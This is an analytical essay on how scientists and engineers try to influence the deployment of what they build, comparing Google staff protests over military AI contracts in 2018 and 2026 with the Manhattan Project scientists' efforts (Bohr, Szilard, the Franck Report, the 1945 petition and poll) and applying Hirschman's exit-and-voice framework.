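# How technical staff try to influence the use of what they build, and what changes outcomes

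## What counts as changing a deployment decision?

A deployment decision is a decision about whether, when, for whom or on what terms to use a technology, which is separate from whether anyone can build it. The scientists and engineers who build a powerful technology seldom have the final say over its use. A government, a company's directors or a paying customer usually does, and technical staff who object must persuade or pressure them. Technical staff have tried to do this since at least the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs in the Second World War. More recent attempts have come from employees of technology companies and of frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

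Two protests at Google had opposite outcomes. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees, by the count in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees asked the chief executive to reject a deal for classified military use of Google's Gemini models, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day.

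Comparing 2018 with 2026 doesn't settle whether staff caused the 2018 outcome, because the 2026 petition was smaller but much else had changed too. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining position, that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists staff used to organise on, and that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Nobody can observe what Google would have done in June 2018 if nobody had signed anything, so the case that staff made the difference has to rest on indirect evidence.

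### The routes open to technical staff

The easiest way for an engineer to try to influence a deployment decision is to give advice, by talking to a manager, writing a memo or sitting on a committee. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop the 2026 deal this way. He was allowed to give advice, but no one was obliged to act on it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and his own framework, which was not evaluated before the company signed.

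A petition shows management how many staff support the advice and who they are. Who signs can matter more than how many. The signers of the 2026 letter included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to its organisers. But signing carries little risk in most workplaces, so a petition gives management only a rough idea of how many signers would go further.

Refusing to work requires more sacrifice. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, stopped working the day after Google announced the classified contract, using up her sick leave and holiday. A company of Google's size can easily manage without one employee. A refusal puts more pressure on the company when many people join it, or when the project depends on someone the company cannot replace. Liguori resigned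 that October and sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human". Resignation permanently withdraws the person's labour and may attract attention, but it also ends their access to the meetings where the next decision is made.

Staff can also disclose what they know to a journalist, a regulator or a legislator. Disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it is whistleblowing, and it exposes the person to retaliation such as dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or legal threats. Whistleblowing mainly brings new parties into the argument. The Maven petition itself came after press reports had revealed the project.

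Someone with a decision right, meaning recognised authority to make, block or delay a decision, does not need to persuade anybody. A safety engineer whose signature is required for a launch has this right, but an ethics board that may only comment does not. Companies can lack it too. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that under the 2026 contract Google has no right to control or veto the government's operational decisions and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks. These terms make sense of the letter's request that Google reject all classified work for the time being. Its organisers considered the proposed safeguards unenforceable, and after signing, the company, and so anyone with influence inside it, would have no say.

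### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for this subject comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how firms, organisations and states find out that they are getting worse. Their customers and members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change things from within, which he called voice. Economists expect exit, in which buyers go elsewhere, revenue falls and management notices. Voice is slower and more political, but management learns from it what is wrong.

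Hirschman argued that a credible threat of exit strengthens voice, since a manager has more reason to listen to someone who could leave and whose departure would hurt. But he also argued that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained hardest. His example was the Nigerian railways. Once lorries offered an alternative, the most demanding shippers switched to them, and the railways lost their loudest critics. Because public money covered the losses, management learned very little from the drop in revenue.

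Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is the attachment that makes people stay and argue for a while (voice) before they leave (exit). It gives voice time to work, but too much loyalty means the threat of exit is not credible.

A rough way to put the bargaining side of this is that management gives way to its staff when

*p × C > K*

where *p* is the chance that staff carry out their threat, *C* is what that would cost the organisation, and *K* is what the concession would cost. Unconditional loyalty pushes *p* towards zero. Scarce skills raise *C*. The treatment that Anthropic received from the Pentagon presumably raised *K* for every other lab. The product *p × C* is one way to measure leverage, meaning what staff can withhold or impose that the decision-maker wants to keep or avoid.

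In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied Hirschman's idea of voice to AI researchers and credited much of their early success to high demand for a small supply of talent. The paper opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that "there aren't enough researchers to go around", so individual researchers have a lot of power. Six years later, a former Google employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that cost-cutting had reduced that power. Both can be right, because leverage depends on the labour market, and a tactic that worked in one year may fail at the same company in another.

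Two more of Hirschman's points apply better to technical staff than to shoppers. The first is that people who leave an organization may still have to live with what it produces. An engineer who quits a weapons laboratory still lives in a world with the weapon, whereas a shopper who stops buying a bad car is rid of it. This gives people a reason to stay and argue, even when the argument is going badly. The second is that colleagues can come to expect dissent from those who stay, make room for it, and discount it, as Hirschman thought happened to officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War.

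Hirschman at first treated voice as a burden that took time, effort and sometimes money. He later came to think that taking part could be a benefit in itself. If so, a long list of signatures need not mean that the signers expected to win.

### Grading an outcome

"The protest worked" can mean anything from a politer press release to the end of a weapons programme. A scale of five grades keeps these apart:

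1. No change.
2. Changed wording or procedure.
3. Delay or narrower use.
4. Withdrawal.
5. Withdrawal that lasted without displacement.

Displacement means that another supplier, team or country carries out the refused project anyway.

In an invented case, a software firm has a program that identifies people by their walk, and a police force wants it for every railway station in a city. In March, forty of the firm's sixty engineers write to the directors in protest. If the directors thank them and sign the contract as drafted, the grade is "no change". If in April they add a clause about responsible use and set up a review panel, the grade is "changed wording or procedure". In June, several engineers refuse to maintain the system, and the firm restricts it to searches for missing children at two stations, which is "narrower use". In October the firm ends the contract, which is "withdrawal".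 The following spring, a competitor sells the police a similar program, which is running in every station by summer.

The final grade is withdrawal, and it is no higher because of displacement. The top grade would have required the firm to stay out and the police to go without. The scale does not rank outcomes by how much good they do. Passengers were better off under June's restriction than a year later, after the withdrawal, even though the withdrawal scores higher.

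Displacement is often partial. The replacement may arrive late, cost more or work worse, and then the refusal has caused some delay. Displacement is also foreseeable, which is why managers bring it up. AFP noted that when the Google staff wrote their letter in April 2026, several companies, including Google, were already competing for the place that Anthropic had left.

A grade for durability needs a date because a decision that has lasted so far can still be reversed. After Maven, Google published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. Belfield judged in 2020 that activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the US military and technology firms. Google's 2026 contract fits "temporarily paused" better than "lastingly complicated". Gains from petitions are prone to reversal because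 petitions usually settle one project without changing who makes the decisions. Two Google employees described this problem in 2018 while circulating a letter against a later project, a censored search engine for China. They called protest against one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Grading an outcome also requires knowing what the organisation had planned to do, and sometimes nobody outside it knows. In April 2018, fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre it had set up with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons. This was a withdrawal if KAIST had been planning such work, but only a change in wording if it had not.

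### Why the causes are hard to read

Grading an outcome correctly doesn't show who brought it about. One difficulty is that famous cases are a selected sample. Suppose ten of a hundred staff protests end in withdrawal. Reporters and historians write up eight of those ten, because a company backing down is news, but only twelve of the ninety failures. The published record then contains eight successes in twenty cases, a rate of 40%, when the true rate is 10%. Defeats also become famous if what followed was terrible enough, as with the petition about the atomic bomb that the physicist Leo Szilard circulated in 1945. So the published record is almost certainly biased, but the direction of the bias is uncertain.

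The research literature draws on the same pool of cases. Belfield reasonably uses prominent episodes from 2013 to 2019 as illustrations, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate. A list is more useful when it includes unsuccessful cases. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* discusses Maven alongside Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government. Hundreds of workers have signed letters and demonstrated against Nimbus since 2021, but as of 2024 neither company had withdrawn.

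Staff pressure also tends to coincide with outside pressure. A project that alarms engineers is likely to alarm journalists, customers and politicians too, and each group encourages the others. Cihon, Schuett and Baum, whose work the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) summarised, describe workers acting alongside the media, nonprofits, investors and public protest. If *S* is the pressure from staff, *O* is the pressure from outsiders and *K* is again the cost of giving way, and the pressures simply add up, then management backs down when *S + O* is greater than *K*. But the staff made the difference only if *O* alone was less than *K*. If outside pressure was enough, management would have backed down without the petition, and the newspapers would probably still have credited the petition. Adding the pressures is a simplification, since staff often supply the information that prompts outsiders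 to act.

Some successes leave no public record, such as when a manager drops a plan on an engineer's advice before announcing it, or never proposes it because the engineers would hate it. Turner's efforts are on the record because they failed and he left. If Google had adopted his framework, he would have had less reason to write about it and may well have had a duty of confidentiality not to. The published record therefore probably understates what advice achieves compared with open protest, and we can't tell from it by how much.

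### Five questions for every case

None of these problems has a full solution, but putting the same questions to each case makes the answers comparable.

1. *Who held the decision?* There is often more than one decision. In 2026 Google decided whether to sell, and the Pentagon decides what to do with what it bought. Staff can have real influence over a company that has little influence over its customer.

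2. *How early did staff act?* Belfield borrows from research on expert groups the finding that they persuade more easily in the early, technical stages of a policy, and when they have access to the people deciding. Contracts can make lateness worse: the Nimbus agreement guaranteed continuity of service and protected it from outside pressure. Staff are not always to blame for being late. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon deal, because Google had never clearly said that it was negotiating one.

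3. *What leverage did they have?* This covers scarce skills, legal risk, embarrassment, and how well the organisation could absorb the loss. Threats that nobody believed count for little here, however many people made them.

4. *Which outsiders helped?* Reporters, customers, courts, investors and legislators may have amplified the staff, or may have been doing most of the work.

5. *What would have happened otherwise?* The most useful evidence is dated. If minutes or letters show that the decision-maker had already settled on a course before the staff spoke, their protest did not cause it. Comparison helps too, with a rival that faced the same press and customers but had a quiet workforce, or with the same company's choice on a similar project that drew no protest. Public explanations are weaker evidence, since a company that gave in to its staff may prefer to call it strategy, and one that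 had commercial reasons to leave may be glad to look as if it had listened.

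## What did the Manhattan Project scientists try, and where did each attempt stop?

In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, brought President Franklin Roosevelt a British study that found an atomic bomb feasible. He mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use such a weapon, which American scientists did not yet do. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that Roosevelt chose to keep American scientists out of nuclear policy and gave it to a small political committee. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord adds that Bush's diaries show one of Bush's aims was to silence the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. In 1945 both men sat on the panel that the government consulted about using the bomb.

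So the scientists began with no right to decide how their work would be used, and officially they weren't even allowed to advise on it. Anyone who wanted a say needed a private way to reach the President.

### Bohr, Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist second only to Einstein in scientific fame, wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. He hoped that bringing the Soviets in as partners would avert an arms race. In 1944 he put this case to Roosevelt and, by Ord's account, convinced him. Roosevelt sent him to Winston Churchill, who rejected the idea out of hand because he opposed concessions to anyone, especially the Soviets.

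Bohr's attempt seems to have stopped at Roosevelt as well as Churchill. In September 1944 the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and made a written agreement that rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control. It also called for inquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. *"Always" the Target?* (Makhijani, 1995) quotes the agreement's passage on using the bomb: when ready, it "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", with a warning that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. Either Roosevelt had changed his mind about Bohr's plan or he had never been as convinced as Bohr thought.

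Bohr's mission gets the grade "no change", but others shared his worries. On 30 September, days after Hyde Park, Bush and James Conant, another senior science adviser, wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They warned him about the limits of secrecy and the danger of a global arms race, and argued for international inspection and exchange of information. Bush was now making part of Bohr's argument, three years after telling the scientists to keep out of policy. Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of the original documents, that two historians trace the memorandum to alarm at Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly.

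### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Like most of his colleagues, he had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left in December 1944, after concluding that Germany was no longer a nuclear threat. According to Makhijani, once Rotblat announced his decision, the project did not allow him to discuss it with his colleagues.

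When Rotblat left, the project lost one physicist, whom it could do without, and nobody else at Los Alamos heard an argument for following him. It's hard to know whether many would have followed him if they had. Rotblat recalled that most of the scientists were "quite content to leave it to others to decide" how their work was used.

The scientists also did not know that the committee of officers and advisers overseeing the project had leaned towards a Japanese target as early as May 1943, which might have mattered to them. The committee's general view was that the best target for the first bomb was a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, in the Pacific, partly because the Germans were more likely than the Japanese to learn something from a bomb that failed to explode. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani in 1995 that he was "amazed" by this, because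 he had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered. The 1943 discussion was speculative, and no one then knew when the bomb would be ready or when the European war would end. But in April 1945 General Leslie Groves, the project's director, wrote to Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

### Szilard's route to Byrnes

Leo Szilard worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the part of the project that had built the first reactor. He came to oppose using the bomb, but had earlier supported it. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a profile from the US Energy Department's technical information office, says he urged Bush to speed up the work in January 1944. He argued that unless the bomb was used in the war, the public would not understand its power or make the sacrifices peace required. In early 1945, with Germany's defeat in sight, he began to question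 what purpose the bomb now served.

In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum to Roosevelt warning that using the bomb might set off an arms race with Russia. It suggested delay, called for international controls, and asked for a cabinet-level committee through which scientists could put their views to the government. Einstein supplied a letter of introduction, although secrecy meant that Szilard could tell him only that there was trouble ahead. Eleanor Roosevelt offered an appointment on 8 May. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he then showed the memorandum to Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, and expected a scolding for going outside official channels. Compton said, "I hope that you will get the President to read this." Compton's assistant told Szilard of Roosevelt's death less than five minutes after he returned to his office.

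Szilard knew nobody who could reach Harry Truman, the new president. He reasoned that so large a project must include someone from Kansas City, Truman's political base, and within three days he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's secretary read the memorandum and passed on the President's suggestion that Szilard see James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilard went in late May with Walter Bartky, the Chicago laboratory's associate director, and the chemist Harold Urey. Byrnes held no office, and none of them understood why Truman had sent them to him. He was Truman's personal representative on the committee then considering the bomb, and would become Secretary of State on 3 July.

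By Szilard's account, the two men disagreed about nearly everything:

- Szilard feared that Russia would soon have a bomb of its own. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium. Szilard thought it very unlikely that so vast a country lacked low-grade ore, which would be good enough.
- Szilard wanted to keep the bomb secret, even untested, until the government had a policy for the postwar world. Byrnes asked how Congress could vote money for atomic research if it saw no results for the two billion dollars already spent.
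- Byrnes thought that a show of American power might make Russia "more manageable" in eastern Europe. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by this, since he expected it to start an arms race that could destroy both countries.

The only detailed record of the conversation is Szilard's tape-recorded account from some fifteen years later. Part of it has independent support, because Byrnes had warned Roosevelt in writing in March 1945 that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism", so he was certainly thinking about Congress. Szilard was also willing to concede a point against himself. Looking back, he thought secrecy would have achieved nothing, because governments don't make policy until something forces them to.

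Szilard's memorandum got no further than Byrnes. On his way home, Szilard visited Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, who was in Washington for a meeting. Oppenheimer thought the Russians would understand if the United States told them beforehand what it meant to do to Japan. Szilard remembered replying that they would understand it only too well.

When Szilard returned to Chicago, he found the project in an uproar. Groves had summoned Bartky and told him that Szilard had committed a grave breach of security by handing Byrnes a secret document. To calm things down, Compton appointed a committee under the physicist James Franck to consider whether and how to use the bomb. The trip to Spartanburg therefore changed procedure only inside the laboratory, where the scientists now had an approved way to write down their objections.

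### The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel

Franck's committee needed to reach the Interim Committee, which was already meeting. Stimson had set it up in May 1945 with Truman's approval. The Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014) gives its official task as studying "temporary war controls and later publicity", but it also considered the bomb's use. Stimson chaired it, and the other members were Byrnes, Bush, Conant and a handful of officials and science administrators. It could only advise the President.

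Four physicists advised the committee as its Scientific Panel: Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. They attended the meeting of 31 May, where, according to the notes in Burr's collection, members discussed the bomb's likely effect on Japan, relations with the Soviet Union and, separately, "undesirable scientists". The members agreed that the most desirable target was a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Lawrence's idea of a harmless demonstration came up over lunch that day, but the others rejected it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 6 June the committee's secretary, Lieutenant Gordon Arneson, listed what the committee had agreed, including the target criteria and an attack "without prior warning".

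Franck's committee finished its report on 11 June. The Interim Committee had by then already recommended the opposite.

### The Franck Report and the Panel's answer

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) made a step-by-step case based on American security. They put little emphasis on the suffering the bomb would cause in Japan.

The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Scientists in other countries already knew the basic physics, and controlling the world's uranium was not realistic, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was bound to have some. Having more bombs would not keep America safe either, because nuclear weapons favoured whoever struck first, and American industry and population were packed into a few large cities. The only real protection, short of dispersing the cities, was international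 agreement. Agreement needed trust, so the way America first revealed the bomb was "of great, perhaps fateful importance". Other countries would hardly believe in the peaceful intentions of a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning.

Franck and colleagues proposed a demonstration before representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. America could then say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." They didn't rule out using the bomb against Japan afterwards, perhaps following an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

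The Franck Report also considers what America should do if international control is hopeless. An arms race would then be certain and would start with the first explosion, so the report advises putting off even a demonstration and using the time to build up America's lead. This makes the report harder to dismiss as idealism, because its case against an early surprise attack doesn't depend on believing that agreement with the Russians is possible. Two passages look like replies to Byrnes, although they don't name him. One rejects the hope that Russia lacks uranium. The other responds to the argument that Congress will want a return on its money by saying that the public already accepts stockpiling poison gas without using it. Szilard, who sat on the committee, had heard both arguments in Spartanburg two weeks earlier.

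In 1945, Franck and colleagues thought that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, in 1949, though Ord cites estimates that spying saved it one or two years.

The Scientific Panel gave its view on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It acknowledged that fellow scientists disagreed, with some wanting a purely technical demonstration and others wanting whatever military use would best induce surrender. The Panel leaned towards the second group. It could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems of atomic power.

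The Panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, while Franck and his colleagues asked how a surprise attack would affect the chances of controlling the bomb afterwards. Franck's group also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will even if dropped on a city. The Panel mentioned the fear that military use would harm later negotiations, but it did not discuss Franck's argument about delaying an arms race, or a demonstration that left open the option of using the bomb later.

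According to OSTI, the Interim Committee agreed with the Panel on 21 June that the bomb should be used as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. The Panel had also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting their suggestions on how to cooperate. The committee agreed only that Truman should mention to the Soviets, at the coming conference in Potsdam, that America was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. This was at most a change in wording or procedure, and the Panel may not have caused even that, since Szilard remembered Stimson as already favouring some notice to the Russians.

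It is unclear how far the Franck Report itself got. *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (Kutchesfahani, 2020) says it went to the Interim Committee. Szilard did not know whether it ever reached Stimson's desk, and *Nuclear Time Capsule* (Vaynman, 2005) finds it unclear how much the administration discussed it. The Panel is the last group known to have considered it. Anyone who read it in Washington also had Compton's commentary. American Diplomacy's *false dissenters* (2001) criticizes Compton for forwarding the Chicago scientists' papers with opinionated summaries, and blames him for the myth that they opposed any atomic attack on Japan. The criticism is fair for the Franck Report, as the passage about later use shows.

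A military censor also marked up the surviving copies in ink. He changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand times" and blotted out the sentence after the explanation that the scientists had built the bomb out of fear of Germany.

### Two versions of a petition

By July Szilard had given up on persuading the government. He wanted the scientists to put their moral objections on record, because he felt the Franck Report had argued only from expediency. The first version of his petition, dated 3 July, asked the President to forbid any use of atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". It drew 59 signatures in Chicago.

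The next day, the British government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, as recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). In *Szilard petition, cover letter*, written the same day, Szilard (1945) asked colleagues at other sites to sign "however small the chance" of influencing events. He wrote that many of them blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their country's crimes, though those Germans had faced risks to life and liberty, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge. Groves also wrote to London that day, seeking evidence against Szilard.

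Some of Szilard's colleagues also resisted the petition. He noticed that almost no chemists had signed and went to their department to ask why. They told him the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. Others offered to sign something milder, so he rewrote the petition.

In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, Szilard (1945) and his co-signers conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". They asked that America not "resort to the use of atomic bombs" until it had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan, and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted the President himself to decide in the light of the moral responsibilities involved. They warned that a nation which set the precedent of using the bomb might have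 to answer for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". American Diplomacy's point holds for this version as well, but it holds less well for the first, which allowed no exception while the current phase of the war lasted.

The petition carries 70 names, including Szilard's, though some accounts give 68 or 71. About twenty signers held posts in chemistry, so the softer wording seems to have worked on the chemists. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee signed, Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson. Larger totals probably include other sites. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* gives 88 signatures and describes copies circulating at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, counts about 150 other scientists in his memoir, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. According to Atomic Archive, Oppenheimer stopped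 the petition at Los Alamos.

### What 150 scientists in Chicago voted for

In the same month Farrington Daniels, who had become director of the Chicago laboratory, ran a secret ballot. He took the questions by hand to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups. Each voter put the number of one option in an envelope. Daniels left out two units but estimated that about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff took part. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these counts:

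| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way that is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
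| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

The first three options, which all allowed military use at some stage, received 131 votes, or 87%. Options 2 and 3, which called for a demonstration followed by another chance to surrender, received 108 votes, or 72%. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history site, sets out both readings. If option 4 is included, 83% wanted some kind of demonstration before full use or instead of it.

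The 87% figure is a correct sum, although Atomic Archive suspects that somebody manipulated the numbers to reach it. But it combines scientists who wanted to show Japanese observers an explosion in an American desert with those who wanted to bomb Japan in the most effective way available. The 72% figure is a much better summary of what the Chicago scientists wanted done first.

Even that figure depends on how option 2 is read, and option 2 had the most votes and the vaguest wording. Daniels's ballot did not define a "military demonstration in Japan". It might have meant a bomb on an isolated naval base, or a bomb on a city followed by a pause. If it counts as an attack, 61% voted for options that began with one. In June, Compton had joined the Panel in seeing no alternative to direct military use. In July, he described option 2 as the "strongly favored procedure" and wrote that it matched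 his own preference. He may have changed his mind, but more likely he regarded a military demonstration as a kind of direct military use, and some of the 69 who voted for option 2 may have thought so too.

Sources also disagree about who wanted the poll. Atomic Archive reports that Groves ordered it when he learned of the petition. Daniels sent his results to Compton and wrote that he was acting on a suggestion in Compton's letter, so Compton at least passed the request on. Groves may have prompted Compton, and he was certainly targeting Szilard by 4 July, but Daniels's memorandum does not mention Groves.

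The date is also uncertain. In the published text, Daniels says everyone voted on "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but that day was a Wednesday. Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) confirm that Thursday was the 19th. JF Ptak Science Books puts the poll before the first bomb test, which took place on 16 July. Thursday 12 July would fit both the weekday and that order of events, in which case the "18" is probably an error by Daniels or a later copyist.

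### Where the petition stopped

Szilard wanted to get the petition to the White House privately, because he suspected that officials would file it until the war was over. Franck and others agreed with the petition but would support it only if it went through regular channels. Szilard gave in, to his later regret. The editors of his *Reminiscences* reconstruct what happened next, partly from archives and partly from a 1963 magazine article:

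1. On 19 July Szilard asked Compton to forward the petition to the President through the War Department.
2. On 24 July Compton sent it, with the poll results, to Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan Project, and urged speed.
3. On 25 July Nichols delivered it to Groves.
4. Groves kept it until 1 August, when a messenger took it to Stimson's office.

The petition stopped in Stimson's office, after Groves had held it for a week in which it might have reached Truman at the Potsdam conference. Truman was still crossing the Atlantic on his way home when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. In a memorandum the following May, Arneson wrote that sending the papers on would have served no useful purpose because the "proper authorities" had already considered and settled the question of use, particularly with the President out of the country. He did not say who decided against sending them.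 There is no sign that Truman saw the petition before Hiroshima, so the grade is "no change".

Ord probably confuses the petition with Szilard's March memorandum in saying that the petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it. The transmittal letters contradict that route, and Byrnes had read the memorandum in Spartanburg several weeks before the petition existed.

Ord also writes that the petition encouraged Groves to act against Szilard and to fire many of the signers. The claim about Szilard has good evidence. Groves asked Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943 (Groves and Lindemann 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). If Szilard had leaked a secret, it could have supported a charge under the Espionage Act. Lindemann replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" and that Szilard had mostly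 worried about an arms race.

The firings are much less certain. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two undated lists of the signers in the same archive file, and he dates them to late 1945 and late 1946. Someone had sorted the names into "Important" and "Not Important" and, in many cases, added the date the person left the project. Dannen thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is possible, but the project was shrinking after the war and people were leaving for ordinary reasons, so a departure date doesn't show that anybody was fired, let alone for signing. To show that, we would need dismissal letters, or evidence that signers lost their jobs more often than colleagues who hadn't signed.

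After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. The Army's officer in Chicago raised no objection to declassifying it, and Szilard notified the White House as a courtesy. Groves then had it reclassified as secret. When Szilard asked for the reason in writing, an intelligence officer sent him a three-page reply that was also classified "Secret". The officer could only guess at Groves's reasons, but he assumed that readers of the petition might conclude that there had been dissension in the project during the war. Both versions of the petition were finally declassified in July 1957.

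## Why did the atomic scientists have so little influence on the bomb's use?

Bohr and Szilard had far better access to power than most people who object to a project, but neither changed how the United States used the bomb. In a case study of the scientists' attempts, the analysts Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded that only the person who makes a decision can reliably affect it. A decision-maker can ignore even someone with prestige, access, expertise and good arguments.

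### How Bush succeeded where Szilard failed

Lerangis develops the argument in Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) by comparing Szilard with Vannevar Bush. In 1940 Bush wanted a new body to run weapons research and report directly to the President. He gathered support in Washington, most importantly from Roosevelt's close adviser Harry Hopkins, who prepared the President before bringing Bush in. Roosevelt approved the plan in less than ten minutes. Bush later conceded that critics were right to call this "an end run" around established channels.

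Once Bush was in charge, he closed that route to everyone else. When Ernest Lawrence pressed him in 1941 to speed up research on fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, Bush replied that he was "running the show" and that Lawrence could complain through the internal procedure or stay outside. Bush disregarded an unofficial copy of the British report on the bomb and went to Roosevelt only when the official one arrived months later. Lerangis sees some sense in this, because a chain of command is of little use if people can change policy by going around it.

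Bush fits the thesis poorly because he was not the decision-maker in 1940, yet he got what he wanted from Roosevelt, who was. Burja and Lerangis could answer that Bush affected decisions reliably only after Roosevelt had given him authority over research. The AI researcher Lauro Langosco, who reviewed their study, accepted a weaker claim, that people who want influence need an accurate model of the institution and a concrete idea of how their efforts would change its decision. He was sympathetic to the stronger claim but not fully convinced.

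The weaker version fits Bush well. It also fits Szilard in 1939, when he assumed officials would take an interest once physicists had shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons. It fits Szilard less well in 1945, because by then he understood the institution well enough to predict that his petition would get buried in official channels, but not well enough to prevent it.

Luck is another possible answer to Burja and Lerangis. A reader of Langosco's review suggested that Roosevelt might have listened to Szilard if the president had lived a little longer. That is unlikely, because Roosevelt had rejected Bohr's plan.

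Even if the scientists had controlled the decision to use the bomb, they could not have secured what they most wanted, international control of atomic energy. Nobody in Washington, including the President, could establish that alone. The American government proposed it in 1946, in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected the terms. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from that failure and includes Bohr's proposals of July 1944 among the plan's forerunners.

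### Secrecy and lateness

Secrecy kept potential allies from finding one another. John Simpson, a young physicist at the Chicago laboratory, later recalled that he had not known about Franck's and Szilard's efforts, according to CERN Courier. Secrecy also cut the scientists off from outsiders. When Einstein learned that Bohr had failed to persuade Churchill, he suggested that they inform leading scientists in other countries, but Bohr thought they should obey the wartime security rules.

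The months after Hiroshima are a partial test of how much secrecy mattered, because the same scientists could now speak in public. The War Department had drafted the May–Johnson bill on postwar atomic research, and younger scientists feared it would put even university research under military secrecy. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) recounts that they sent representatives to Washington, opened an office within a month and found members of Congress and journalists eager to meet them. By the end of 1945 the bill was in trouble, and a rival bill put atomic energy under a civilian commission. The younger scientists succeeded even though Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had signed a letter urging Congress to pass the War Department's bill quickly.

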